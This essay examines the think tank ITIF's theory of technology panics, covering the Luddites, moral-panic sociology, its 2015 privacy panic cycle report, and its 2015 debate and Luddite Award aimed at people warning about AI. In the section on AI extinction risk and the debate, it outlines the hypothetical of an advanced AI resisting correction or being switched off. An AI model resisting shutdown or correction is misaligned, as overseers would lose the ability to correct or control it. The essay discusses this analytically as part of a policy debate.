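# ITIF's tech-panic theory and its 2015 Luddite Award to people warning about AI

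## ITIF, the Luddites and the idea of a technology panic

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a technology policy think tank in Washington, DC. Its analysts hold that new technologies tend to set off exaggerated fears, which fade once people have used the technology for a while. They have applied this view to artificial intelligence since 2015. In January 2016 ITIF gave its 2015 "Luddite Award", a mock prize for holding back innovation, to Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others who had warned that AI could threaten humanity. It has answered later warnings in much the same terms. ITIF borrows from the story of the English machine-breakers who gave the prize its name, and from a sociologist's theory of public alarm based on newspaper coverage of teenagers at the seaside.

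### What ITIF wants

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and is its president. He was previously vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, according to *Robert Atkinson*, a profile by the US Economic Development Administration. Daniel Castro directs ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, which works on data and AI policy. ITIF says the centre helped shape a 2019 law on open government data and an executive order in which President Trump backed the American AI industry.

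In its statement of principles, ITIF calls innovation "almost always a force for good". It argues that economic policy should aim to raise income per head, and that the best way to do this is to speed up innovation, with redistribution a distant second. Governments should therefore not shield companies or occupations from new competitors, though they should help people and regions adjust if they lose out. ITIF accepts regulation that serves a reasonable public goal at the least possible cost, provided officials judge each technology on objective criteria and don't give in to "the passions of the day". It believes that policymakers who are in doubt should nearly always favour more innovation.

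ITIF objects to people who want the state to hold a technology back, but it is not libertarian. It asks for "limited, but smart state action", which in practice means public money for research and skills, government agencies that adopt new technology, and support for key industries. It claims credit for the regional innovation hubs in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making, and for an Energy Department office with more than $20 billion to spend on clean-energy demonstration projects. Companies with a stake in AI help to fund ITIF's work. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX among those that gave more than $10,000 in a fiscal year.

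### The Luddites of 1811–1816

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines during a long war with Napoleon's France. National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* recounts that the war brought food shortages and higher taxes, and that unemployment rose sharply in districts where skilled textile workers already feared for their jobs. Cloth workers had first protested and lobbied Parliament, according to an interview published as *There's No Shame in Being a Luddite*. On 11 March 1811, troops in Nottingham broke up a crowd demanding more work and better wages. That night, workers smashed textile machinery in a nearby village, and similar attacks eventually spread across about 70 miles of the country.

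Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence. The Luddites burned some factories, and in Yorkshire they killed a mill owner, but according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, they suffered more violence than they inflicted. In April 1812 the owner of a mill near Manchester had his men fire into a crowd of about 2,000, killing at least three people, and soldiers killed at least five more the next day. Courts had many Luddites hanged or transported to Australia before the last disturbance in 1816.

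The Luddites objected to certain employers more than to machinery. Many were skilled machine operators, and the stocking frame, a common target, was a knitting machine whose design was more than 200 years old. Kevin Binfield, who edited a collection of the Luddites' writings, told the magazine that they "were totally fine with machines". They attacked only employers who they thought used machines in a "fraudulent and deceitful" way to avoid the trade's normal terms of work. They wanted machines to make good-quality products and to be run by workers who had served an apprenticeship and earned a decent wage. In Nottinghamshire, they objected specifically to "wide frames", which produced cheap stockings, and "colting", the hiring of workers who had not served an apprenticeship. According to Everything Everywhere's *The Luddites*, a podcast history, the raiders often left other machines in the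 same district alone. Their leader, General Ned Ludd, was fictional. The protesters took him from a story about an apprentice who flattened his stocking frame with a hammer after being scolded.

ITIF uses "Luddite" in its later, looser sense, which suggests a stubborn, unthinking resistance to any change. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* criticises even historians for applying the word to machine-breakers in general. When ITIF (2015) published its nominees for that year's award, it presented Ludd as a real Englishman who had led a movement to destroy mechanised looms. In its view, the "neo-Luddites" had swapped sledgehammers for "bad ideas". It applied the label to people who warned about AI, campaigners against genetically modified food, states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, and a paper industry that opposed electronic labelling.

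*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a February 2016 essay in ACM Ubiquity, objected to the history behind the award. It pointed out that the Luddites never set out to stop all innovation, and that the machines they smashed did threaten their jobs. The essay quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who accepts that mechanisation eventually raised British living standards but doubts that typical workers gained anything in its early stages, when skilled workers often lost the most.

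The critic has the stronger argument. The mistake about Ned Ludd barely weakens ITIF's case on AI, since most readers take "Luddite" in the modern sense anyway. It matters more if the Luddites are used as an example of a false alarm. They expected to lose their wages and the value of their training, and many did. The country as a whole later grew richer, but that doesn't make them wrong about what would happen to them. Their complaint was also about who would gain and who would lose from the machines, which is very different from a warning that a machine might harm everyone.

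### From moral panic to technopanic

The idea of a panic comes from sociology. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Stanley Cohen (1972) studied the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups who caused disturbances at seaside resorts in the 1960s. One newspaper editor called the disturbances "without parallel in English history". Cohen defined a moral panic as a process that begins when people come to see a condition, episode, person or group as a threat to society's values and interests. The mass media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians man "the moral barricades", and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. People then develop ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Afterwards the condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible, so Cohen's definition allows for problems that persist.

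Cohen also wrote, in an introduction to the 2002 edition, that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated it, either in itself or compared with more serious problems, not that it doesn't exist. Whether the label fits therefore depends on proportion, which is sometimes easy to check and sometimes not. In his hypothetical easy case, about 200 false asylum claims succeed each year, and a simple count shows that talk of a country "flooded" with bogus asylum seekers is out of proportion. He conceded that counting does not settle how morally grave something is. Counting is also not much help with a harm that lies wholly in the future.

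By the time Garland (2008) reviewed the idea in *On the concept of moral panic*, calling something a moral panic had become a common way to dismiss hype in public debate. Garland, a sociologist at New York University, gives a cautionary example. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to write another debunking the alarm over child pornography on the internet. He had assumed that such material was rare, but his research convinced him that there was a great deal of it, that much of it was worse than most people imagine, and that the public was paying it too little attention.

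Fears about children online also brought technology into the theory. In *To Catch a Predator?* (2008), Alice Marwick, then a doctoral student, used the name "technopanics" for moral panics over contemporary technology. They centre on new media, treat young people's use of those media as a kind of sickness, and end in attempts to control either the young or the companies that make the products. Her first case was the panic over "cyberporn". In July 1995 *Time* magazine ran a cover story on it that relied on a study by Martin Rimm, who reported that 83.5% of online images were pornographic. Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but Congress went on to pass the Communications Decency Act, whose ban on indecent material the Supreme Court later struck down. Her second case was MySpace, an early social network that politicians described as a hunting ground for predators. In 2006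 the House of Representatives passed a bill to keep such sites out of schools and libraries, with 410 votes in favour, but it died in the Senate. Marwick objected to the legislation. She granted that both panics had "roots in legitimate concerns" and said that the true extent of the harms was not her main subject.

Adam Thierer, a writer on technology policy, took up the word that July in *Technopanics and the Great Social Networking Scare* (2008), a post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose stated purpose is to keep politicians' hands off the internet. Five years later, as a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, he developed a full theory of it in a paper. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) defined a technopanic as "an intense public, political, and academic response"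 to the arrival or use of media or technologies, especially by the young. Thierer allowed that the supposed victim might be privacy or security and not only children, which extended the concept to many more fears. In his view, the mark of a true panic is an effort to demonise a technology and then to control it.

Its driver is "threat inflation", a term from foreign-policy studies for alarm that goes beyond what a disinterested analysis would support. One of Thierer's examples is a water pump that failed in Springfield, Illinois, in November 2011. A state intelligence centre reported a cyber-intrusion, newspapers blamed foreign hackers, and a congressman called the incident a wake-up call. Federal investigators then found that a contractor had logged in to check the system while travelling in Russia, and that the pump had broken down for unrelated mechanical and electrical reasons.

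Thierer gave six causes for such episodes, on top of a general human tendency to judge risks badly:

- Parents and policymakers worry about media that they did not grow up with.
- People remember the past as better than it was and distrust what is unfamiliar, an attitude whose milder forms Thierer calls "soft Ludditism".
- Bad news sells. Journalists and advocates supply it, and audiences pay more attention to it than to good news.
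- Advocacy groups raise money on fear, and companies use it to sell protective products or to bring regulators down on a rival.
- Academics and intellectuals look down on technologies that the masses or the young adopt first.
- People expect a message to influence others more than it influences them, which psychologists call the third-person effect, and so they favour restrictions for other people's good.

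These forces reinforce one another in what Thierer called a "fear cycle". He was much less sure why the cycle stops. He suggested that new fears might crowd out old ones, the media might lose interest, or people might adapt, but he left the question to future research. ITIF's own 2015 version has four stages and includes a definite decline in fear.

The list is a persuasive account of why people overreact, but it doesn't show whether they have overreacted in a given case. Nostalgic parents and attention-seeking journalists would raise the alarm about harmful and harmless technologies alike, and only evidence about the technology can distinguish the two. Thierer thought different fears called for different responses, ranging from leaving people to adapt, through education and advance regulation, to prohibition. Hammers belong at the permissive end, although people do get hurt by them. He put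 uranium at the other end, where a ban on private ownership is potentially the right policy because free access could be catastrophic. He called such cases extreme and then turned to the internet.

### The warning about AI and human extinction

ITIF disputes the warning that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who see such a risk argue roughly as follows. Developers are trying to build systems that outperform people, and they may one day reach superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has a reliable method for making such a system pursue the goals its makers intended. If its goals were even slightly wrong, being corrected or switched off would interfere with them, so the system would tend to resist, and it might be capable enough to succeed.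 The argument does not require the machine to be malicious or conscious. Every step is open to dispute, though an ACM Ubiquity essay mainly about name-calling accepts that it is at least plausible that AI could spiral out of human control. Fears about jobs or privacy are different in kind, because those harms affect only some people, appear while there is still time to change the law, and leave society able to try again. Extinction allows no second try, and years of trouble-free use of weaker systems are only slight evidence about a much stronger one. This also makes the warning hard to test, because its supporters have no past case to point to and its critics cannot refute it just by observing that humanity has survived so far. The warning also fits poorly under the heading of moral panic, a term Garland reserves for threats to a group's moral code. He classes the fear of nuclear disaster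 or global warming separately, as an uncertainty about material hazards.

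## The 2015 report on the privacy panic cycle

In September 2015, Daniel Castro and his ITIF colleague Alan McQuinn published *The Privacy Panic Cycle*, a report on fears that new technologies will harm privacy. They added an ending to Thierer's fear cycle and compared their version to the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle," in which excitement about an invention overshoots and later settles. ITIF believes that many people have learned to see through marketing hype but understand the matching cycle of fear much less well.

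### Four stages and three turning points

In the first stage, Trusting Beginnings, few people have the technology and hardly anyone worries about it. The stage ends at the "point of panic", when privacy advocates start raising the alarm. ITIF's account of the launch event, *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015), calls these advocates "privacy fundamentalists", a term it credits to the privacy researcher Alan Westin.

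In the next stage, Rising Panic, journalists carry the advocates' claims to politicians and the public, and each group adds to the alarm. In a typical claim from 2015, EPIC, a privacy group pressing for federal rules on drones, called their spread "one of the most significant threats to privacy faced by Americans today". Castro and McQuinn also blamed the people companies hire to manage privacy risks, whose jobs, they argued, depend on clients staying worried. Fear then reaches its peak, the "height of hysteria".

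In the third stage, Deflating Fears, consumers take over from the advocates. They try the product, find it useful and notice that the predicted disaster has not happened. Smaller scares may interrupt the decline in fear. At the "point of practicality", the public enters the last stage, Moving On. By then, according to ITIF's press release *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015), the vast majority of consumers no longer believe what the advocates told them. As memories fade, the next invention starts the cycle again.

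In this account, fear falls mainly because people become familiar with a technology, and some independent evidence supports this. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a psychological study, found that people who grew up with a technology were less inclined to think it corrupts the young. People also judged less harshly when they were first asked to recall their own experience. However, most of the evidence is correlational, and it concerns the corruption of youth, not privacy. Familiarity could also calm people about a technology that harms them.

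Castro and McQuinn also wrote that fears fade because attitudes adjust and because "social norms dissuade many practices that are feasible but undesirable". In a statement to a US Senate forum, Castro (2023) added that courts clarify how existing law applies and that businesses respond to complaints. But if a company drops a practice because customers objected, the fear fades even though the objection was sound and it worked. The curve of public fear would therefore look the same after a successful warning as after a false alarm.

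The curve is a sketch of public fear rising and then falling over time. Castro and McQuinn used a single line for every technology and marked on it where they believed each current one stood. *The Sky is Not Falling*, Castro's (2015) slides for the launch, named only one measured series, a count of articles about RFID and privacy from 2000 to 2015, in two-year periods. A count for one technology can't establish a common path for all of them, and press coverage is only a rough guide to what the public feels.

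### The Kodak camera

ITIF's oldest example is George Eastman's portable camera of 1888. It was expensive at $25 but cheaper than the older wet-plate cameras, and its subjects no longer had to hold still for a minute or more. People could therefore photograph strangers without asking or being noticed. Empoprise-BI (2015), a technology blog, reproduces much of ITIF's evidence for the panic that followed. The *Hartford Courant* told readers to "beware the Kodak", since a sedate citizen photographed in a moment of hilarity might find the picture being passed around his Sunday-school class. Other papers wrote about the "Kodak fiend", who took pictures that were unflattering or without permission. In his first week as president, Theodore Roosevelt told a boy who tried to photograph him that he ought to be ashamed of himself.

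One beach resort put up a notice forbidding Kodaks, according to *Camera fiends*, and the Washington Monument also banned them for a time. Other evidence of hysteria is weaker. The *Hawaiian Gazette* described the Kodak fiend as merciless and omnipresent, but the writer was at least partly joking, since the text preserved by Luminous-Lint, a photography archive, ends by advising readers to "keep cool, stand erect, and wear a kindly face".

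Americans kept buying cameras. Eastman began selling the Brownie for a dollar in 1900, and by 1905 a third of American households had a camera, according to Smithsonian magazine. Today most people have one in their phone. So far the history fits ITIF's curve well.

The camera fits the panic cycle less well when its abuses are included. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* describes several. In the year the Kodak appeared, the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock had a photographer arrested for selling pictures with the heads of "innocent women" on other women's naked bodies. In 1904 a studio photographer sold a portrait of Elizabeth Peck, a widow who did not drink, to a whiskey company, which printed it beside a testimonial from a nurse who had supposedly enjoyed the product for years. A flour company put the face of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, on 25,000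 advertisements around her home town without asking her.

Roberson sued and lost in 1902, when New York's highest court held that the common law contained no right to privacy. Newspapers were furious, and at its next session the state legislature banned using a person's likeness in advertising or trade without written consent. Georgia's supreme court soon recognised a similar right, and almost every other state followed.

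The camera had influenced legal thinking by then. In "The Right to Privacy," published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1890, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained of "instantaneous photographs" invading domestic life, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, a guide for lawyers, treats that article as the intellectual source of New York's law and New York as the first jurisdiction with a modern privacy law. RealClearBooks' *Privacy and the Good Life* (2024) calls the reaction to the Kodak a moral panic and also credits it with provoking Warren and Brandeis.

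Lawyers who dislike such laws describe a similar sequence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article that finds that legal responses to technology tend to overreach, sums it up as "We marvel, then we fear, then we regulate." ITIF's four stages leave out regulation and go straight from fear to comfort.

Both readings of the Kodak are partly right. ITIF is right about the fear that filled the newspapers, since people did get used to being photographed in the street, and the New York law did nothing to stop such photography. But the commercial use of strangers' faces did hurt people, and it became less of a worry partly because legislatures and courts gave the victims a remedy.

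### RFID tags

After the camera, ITIF's history covers the transistor, which made listening devices small enough to hide. Alarm about electronic eavesdropping spread in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The report's other main case is radio-frequency identification (RFID). An RFID tag is a tiny chip with an antenna that transmits an identifying code to a nearby reader. Manufacturers and shops wanted to put the tags on goods to track stock through the supply chain.

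Critics expected RFID tags to stay active after a sale, so that a coat or a book would identify its owner to any scanner within range. In November 2003, fifteen privacy and consumer organisations asked manufacturers to hold off voluntarily on using the tags. Their joint statement, which the ACLU published as *RFID Position Statement*, warned that improper use could reduce or eliminate anonymous shopping and threaten civil liberties. The Nation's *The Trouble with RFID* reported the organisations' fear that systems built to track boots and books would end up tracking people.

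The best-known opponent of RFID was Katherine Albrecht, who led a group called Consumers Against Supermarket Privacy Invasion and Numbering. The group first campaigned against supermarket loyalty cards, with little success, but its campaign against RFID was more successful. In 2003 it organised protests against a trial by the clothing company Benetton, and The MIT Press Reader's *Radio-Frequency Identification* says that the protests ended the trial. The group also protested against a "smart shelf" that Walmart was testing in Massachusetts.

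ITIF took part in the dispute over RFID chips long before its 2015 report recounted it. ITIF's *RFID* (2006) records a conference debate in which Atkinson told Albrecht that she vastly overstated the risks and largely dismissed the benefits, such as cheaper supply chains, self-service checkouts and less lost luggage. Seven years later, California backed away from putting the chips in driving licences. ITIF's *RFID* (2013) blamed privacy fundamentalists for spreading misinformation, and pointed out that an RFID reader had to be within an inch or two of such a chip to read it.

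Castro's article count concerns this case, and even a steep fall in coverage would be hard to interpret. Readers may have learned that the tags were harmless, as ITIF thinks, or editors may have found something newer. Or the critics may have won some of what they wanted, since Benetton ended its trial and California dropped its plan. Officials were also writing guidance by then. *RFID and Privacy Law* notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, published technical guidelines for RFID in April 2007 that included security standards and linked security to privacy. Choosing between these explanations would require information about what shops did with the tags, which an article count doesn't provide.

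Surveys come closer to measuring fear. A few months after the report, ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* cited a 2016 Pew Research Center poll in which Americans found older technologies, such as workplace cameras and loyalty cards, more acceptable than newer ones, such as smart thermostats and devices that let an insurer monitor a car. Respondents accepted cameras at work to catch thieves by 54% to 24%. In a 2005 survey, only 15% had agreed with that use and 43% had disagreed. On loyalty cards, 52% of Americans in 2004 worried about how much information supermarkets collected, while 32% in 2016 called the exchange of data for discounts unacceptable.

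The large change in opinion on workplace cameras is better evidence for ITIF's theory than the article count, though ITIF conceded that the surveys used different methods. The loyalty-card figures also come from different questions, and a shopper can worry about a scheme and still think the discount is worth it. Comparing old and new technologies also doesn't show that any one of them has become more accepted, since the unpopular ones may have disappeared. ITIF did make a testable prediction that concern about the newer technologies would be lower if Pew repeated the survey in a few years.

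### The two costs and the case of Google Glass

Castro and McQuinn wanted policymakers to act on the cycle because they thought panics did harm, such as slowing the adoption of new technology. Their example was Google Glass, a computer with a camera, worn like spectacles. Seven in ten consumers said they would not use it because of privacy concerns. Wearers were nicknamed "Glassholes", and a bar in Seattle made customers take the device off.

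ITIF also argued that politicians who listen to exaggerated fears may block a useful technology or fail to promote it. It held that pressure from privacy advocates had helped to delay smart electricity meters and electronic identification in the United States. Castro advised politicians to put little weight on polls that show public concern, and to legislate against clear harms instead of hypothetical ones.

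Each of these harms depends on the fear being unfounded. If seven in ten people dislike the idea of a camera on a stranger's face, their refusal to buy one may be reasonable, and the bar's other customers had an interest too. Glass also fits the cycle poorly. ITIF presented wearables like Glass as a case then in progress, but its summary of the report described Glass as discontinued. Consumers therefore never had the long experience with it that the theory says reduces fear, and nobody can say whether they would have accepted it.

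### What the first readers made of it

Tim Henwood (2015) replied to the report that November in *Panic in Privacy City*, on the website of New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner. He summarised the cycle fairly but objected that Castro and McQuinn had ignored the effect of the warnings, since a prediction may fail because people acted on it. He argued that each scare helps to improve privacy in later products, as companies learn what the risks are and lawmakers develop rules, until most people are comfortable.

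He added that many scares start from real research. That year's demonstration that hackers could break into a Jeep came after the industry had ignored years of warnings. A sensible business keeps unlikely but severe events on its risk register even if they never happen. Slaw's *Privacy Panic Cycle*, a Canadian legal commentary, likewise accepted that panics about new technology are common but argued against dismissing them all as baseless.

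Henwood's objection works well for the camera and for RFID, where specific people changed specific practices after complaints. But it doesn't justify exaggeration, since a sober warning might have produced the same law with less fuss. An advocate could also use Henwood's argument to claim credit for any disaster that doesn't happen, so each case needs evidence of what changed and why.

Thierer spoke at the report's launch. In the Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (2015), he called it an important contribution to the study of panics. His main complaint was that ITIF avoided saying what kind of privacy harm would be serious enough to panic about, though he admitted that his own work had the same weakness. He also thought it unfair to accuse privacy professionals of stoking fear, since in his experience many of them spend their time calming such fears, and he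 said that ITIF had lumped moderate advocacy groups together with a small, noisy core.

Thierer also wanted some remedies and suggested education, better tools for users, and existing law, including lawsuits and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. Privacy lawsuits are partly a legacy of the Kodak affair, so that remedy exists partly because an earlier generation was alarmed.

Castro said at the report's launch that he did not want to vilify privacy advocates, who help to identify harm to consumers, but he asked them to concentrate on realised harms. Waiting for harm to occur works badly unless the first victims can be compensated and the practice reversed. All the speakers at the launch agreed that government uses of technology deserved more care, and one worried that officials might cite the report to excuse their own intrusions.

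The cycle is also hard to apply while a dispute is still going on, because a peak can be identified only after concern has declined. In 2015 Castro and McQuinn put behavioural advertising and facial recognition near the top of the curve, with drones, wearables and connected household devices still climbing. Placing a fear near the peak implies a prediction that it will soon fall, but an observer who sees concern rising cannot tell from that alone whether it will fade, level off or prove justified. ITIF also set no time limit, so if a fear lasts for twenty years, a believer in the cycle can say that the peak is still to come. The same problem applies to the Center for Data Innovation's (2023) extension of the theory to generative AI.

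### Search engines, face recognition and tracking since 2015

Some of what people feared has since happened with three of the technologies that ITIF listed as current in 2015. Search engines are the mildest case. Castro told the senators in 2023 that attackers had once used them to find credit-card numbers, passwords and Social Security numbers on the internet. People then became more careful about what they published, and Google built a tool for finding and removing personal details. These responses reduced a real harm, which fits Henwood's account of how fear declines, even though Castro is one of the authors he was criticising.

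Critics of facial recognition feared that someone could use it to identify people in a crowd without their knowledge. *Blown To Bits* (Abelson, Ledeen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Taylor Swift concert in California in 2018 at which fans stopped at a video kiosk to watch clips of her. A camera in the kiosk sent pictures of their faces to a "command post" in Nashville for facial recognition. The FBI has also searched visa and driving-licence photographs for suspects' faces, largely without the knowledge of the people photographed. By 2023 Castro was listing the tracking of people in public places among the privacy implications of AI. He argued that such surveillance was an old problem that general privacy law should cover, and he asked Congress to set accuracy standards for federally funded systems. The covert use that critics described was practical within three years of the report, although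 these examples don't amount to constant tracking of everyone.

Behavioural advertising, which selects adverts by tracking what people do online, is the best test of ITIF's last stage because one study followed the same people for almost a decade. For *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023, and 25 completed all four rounds. At first most saw nothing wrong with giving an app access to their contacts or photographs, since it seemed to need them. Then they began to see adverts related to what they had just looked at in another app. They grew suspicious, switched off permissions and searched less freely. By 2023 most had stopped taking these precautions.

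Twenty of the 25 went through all three phases. Outwardly, their path resembles ITIF's curve, with trust followed by alarm and then calm, but in the interviews participants gave a different reason for the calm. One had seen no security problem in 2014, was turning off permissions in 2020, and said in 2023, "now I basically do nothing, because it cannot be solved at all". Others had suffered actual losses. A fraudster used one participant's leaked information to cheat their child out of a large sum, and another found that someone had taken out a mortgage with their stolen identity.

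The sample is small, the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts, and China's all-purpose apps are unusually hard to avoid, so the study is not a basis for estimating how many Americans have given up in the same way. Three of the 25 participants kept up their protective measures to the end, one never cared about privacy, and one had given up before the study began. Even so, the study shows that people can stop acting on a fear while still believing it. Under ITIF's definition, people have reached Moving On only when they no longer believe the fear.

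### Orben's Sisyphean cycle

Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, found the same repetition and explained it differently. She named her model after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder up a hill every time it rolls back down. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the cycle starts when people worry about a new technology, usually because of how it may affect the young. Politicians pass the question to scientists, who have no theory that carries over from radio to television or from television to phones, so they start again from nothing. Before they have an answer, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

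In her own research, Orben found that technology use had a tiny association with how adolescents feel, about as large as that of eating potatoes, the magazine Future reports. She agrees with ITIF that much of the reaction to new technology is wasteful. In her abstract, reprinted in New Savanna's *Cycles of technology panics* (2020), she calls the resulting investment in research "often inefficient and ineffective". But she blames much of this on her own profession and on the politicians who rely on it. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes her warning that psychology could become "an accomplice" to the cycle if it does not change its methods.

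The two models differ most over how a panic ends. In ITIF's version, the public learns that the fear was wrong. Reviewing past panics, Orben wrote that "in none of these cases does evidence ameliorate society's concerns", because people turn to the next technology before researchers have settled the question about the last one. An old fear that nobody mentions any more may never have been properly investigated, so it would be a mistake to count it as a false alarm.

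Castro therefore wants governments to wait for clear harm. Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University have since argued in *Science* that proof of harm comes too late under the present system. According to the University of Cambridge, they say that technology companies underfund safety research, withhold data from the outside scientists who do it instead, and then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to regulate. They propose public registers of technology-related harms and want testing of remedies to start on less evidence. They would require even less evidence when a company obstructs independent research and keeps its own safety testing secret.

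## The 2015 Luddite Award and ITIF's case against the AI warnings

ITIF addressed fears about AI a few months before it published its report on privacy panics. On 30 June 2015 it held a public debate in Washington with two researchers who thought the danger was real, and the following January it gave its mock Luddite Award to people who shared their view. Despite the award, both sides wanted research on making AI safe. They disagreed about how soon anyone needed to worry and whether public talk of extinction did more harm than good.

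### The debate of 30 June 2015

ITIF's announcement of the event, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), cited the concerns of Musk and Bill Gates, listed that year's films about digital villains, and added that other people considered such fears "hyperbolic nonsense". Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, lists five panellists. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, thought the risk was serious. So did Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. Atkinson argued against them. Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly agreed with him, and Ronald Arkin, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, was in between.

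Russell complained that AI researchers were all working on pieces of general-purpose intelligence without a plan for what would follow if they succeeded. He compared this to driving humanity towards a cliff and hoping to run out of fuel on the way, the image that gave CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015) its headline. He wanted researchers to build "value-aligned" machines instead, which would pursue what people actually want. InsideSources reported him as arguing that a powerful machine with other goals could be dangerous, especially if it worked out how to avoid being turned off.

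He expected this to be difficult because people disagree about values, which makes it hard even to state the right goals for a machine. He also thought the work couldn't wait until the danger was obvious. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, he compared AI to climate change and nuclear weapons, where nobody can reverse the damage after a tipping point.

Soares told the audience that "the call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI.'" He said that every year people put thousands of person-years and billions of dollars into making machines more capable, and very little time into getting them to conform to humanity's goals. He also argued that even a 5% chance that AI would wipe out the human race would be an enormous problem. With a world population of a little over seven billion, that works out to an expected loss of more than 350 million lives. Soares offered the 5% as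 a hypothetical, not an estimate of the real odds, but it shows that someone who merely thinks extinction is unlikely isn't confident enough to set the matter aside.

Atkinson replied that he expected "incredibly intelligent machines but not intentionality", and thought people who expected autonomous, self-aware systems any time soon were too optimistic about the science. AI was going to relieve poverty and cure diseases, he said, and the country should be doubling or tripling its research, but apocalyptic talk discouraged it. He accused some of the panel of advocating Luddism, and he rebuked Soares, Arkin and even Veloso for earlier remarks that might suggest to policymakers and journalists that "we could all die".

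Atkinson seems to have meant by intentionality a will of the machine's own, which Russell's argument doesn't require. A chess program has no desires in any ordinary sense, but it will still take an opponent's queen if that helps it win. Russell was worried about a far more capable system working towards a goal that people had stated badly, and that goal alone would give the system reason to resist being switched off. To answer him, Atkinson would have had to make the much stronger claim that a machine without intentionality cannot plan and act towards an end, and the chess program is already a small counterexample. The distinction between having a will and acting towards a goal matters more now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own.

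The timing argument has a similar gap. Atkinson said that machines would not have intentionality for a very long time, and in CIO's report he concluded, "so let's worry about it for a very long, long time". He presumably meant that the worrying could wait, but taken literally, his sentence is close to Russell's call for a long period of preparation before the machines arrived.

Veloso doubted that anyone would combine abilities such as language and planning in one machine. Even if robots could play football very well by 2050, she said, they still wouldn't be able to scramble eggs or walk down a corridor and turn left. She also argued that although texting causes road deaths, nobody proposes to take it off phones. Instead, governments make rules about texting at the wheel, and people keep the benefit. That approach is sensible when a harm comes in many separate accidents and people can learn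 from each one, but it doesn't help with a harm like Russell's tipping point, where there might be no chance to learn from the first accident. But Veloso also asked for more research money to build protections into future systems.

Arkin fits neither camp. He said society could not leave these questions to AI researchers or roboticists, whom he called "an arrogant crew", himself included. As a modest remedy, he later suggested that researchers applying to the National Science Foundation should explain the social implications of their technology, without an ethics panel to judge their answers.

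According to ITIF's summary of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, the panellists' estimates of the time until superhuman machines ranged from 5 to 150 years. Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions "should be happening now", so everyone on the stage supported starting safety research in 2015. Atkinson objected to "doomsday scenarios", which he thought could dry up research funds or cause a backlash that would halt progress.

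### Ten nominees and a public vote

ITIF (2015) had launched the Luddite Awards six months earlier, in January, with ten nominees for the year 2014. They included the National Rifle Association, for opposing smart guns, and "media and pundits", for claiming that robots were killing jobs. The first winners, according to The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015), were four states that had stopped the carmaker Tesla from selling directly to customers. Musk, who runs Tesla, was among the nominees in the awards' second year.

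ITIF (2015) published the second list on 21 December and invited the public to vote online. Two of the ten nominations concerned AI. ITIF nominated "alarmists", including "respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking", for touting an AI apocalypse, and advocates of a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking again and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Other nominees included governments that favoured taxi drivers over the passengers of car-sharing services, states that banned red-light cameras, and California's governor, for vetoing the RFID chips in driving licences that ITIF had defended two years earlier.

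The alarmists are an odd fit among the nominees. ITIF said the award was for stymieing technological progress, and the other nominees had each restricted or campaigned against a particular product or practice, whereas the alarmists had issued a warning. ITIF therefore had to argue that the warning itself would hold AI back, which Atkinson did in the report that accompanied the list.

Atkinson wrote that "paranoia about evil machines" had been part of popular culture for more than 200 years and that the year's films kept it going. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had done much to make the subject respectable with his book *Superintelligence*. In Atkinson's account, Bostrom thought machines would develop goals incompatible with ours and then try to enslave or exterminate us. International Business Times (2015) quotes the report as saying that anyone who thinks devices like IBM's Watson or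 a learning thermostat will take over the world has misunderstood "what AI is and where it stands today". Atkinson allowed that it was open to debate whether machines would ever be fully autonomous, but he said it "should not be debatable" that the day was a long way off. In Gizmodo's fuller quotation, he put it at "more like a century than a decade".

Atkinson argued that the warnings would do harm by reducing funding. He said doomsday scenarios made it harder for the public, politicians and scientists to support research, since no legislator would want to be known for backing the technology that ended humanity. Funding could dry up, "other than money for how to control, rather than enable AI". In June he had supported spending on safety, but here he treated it as what would be left after what he considered the real research had lost its budget. Russell saw the two as one subject, because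 he thought a machine that doesn't do what its owner wants is badly made.

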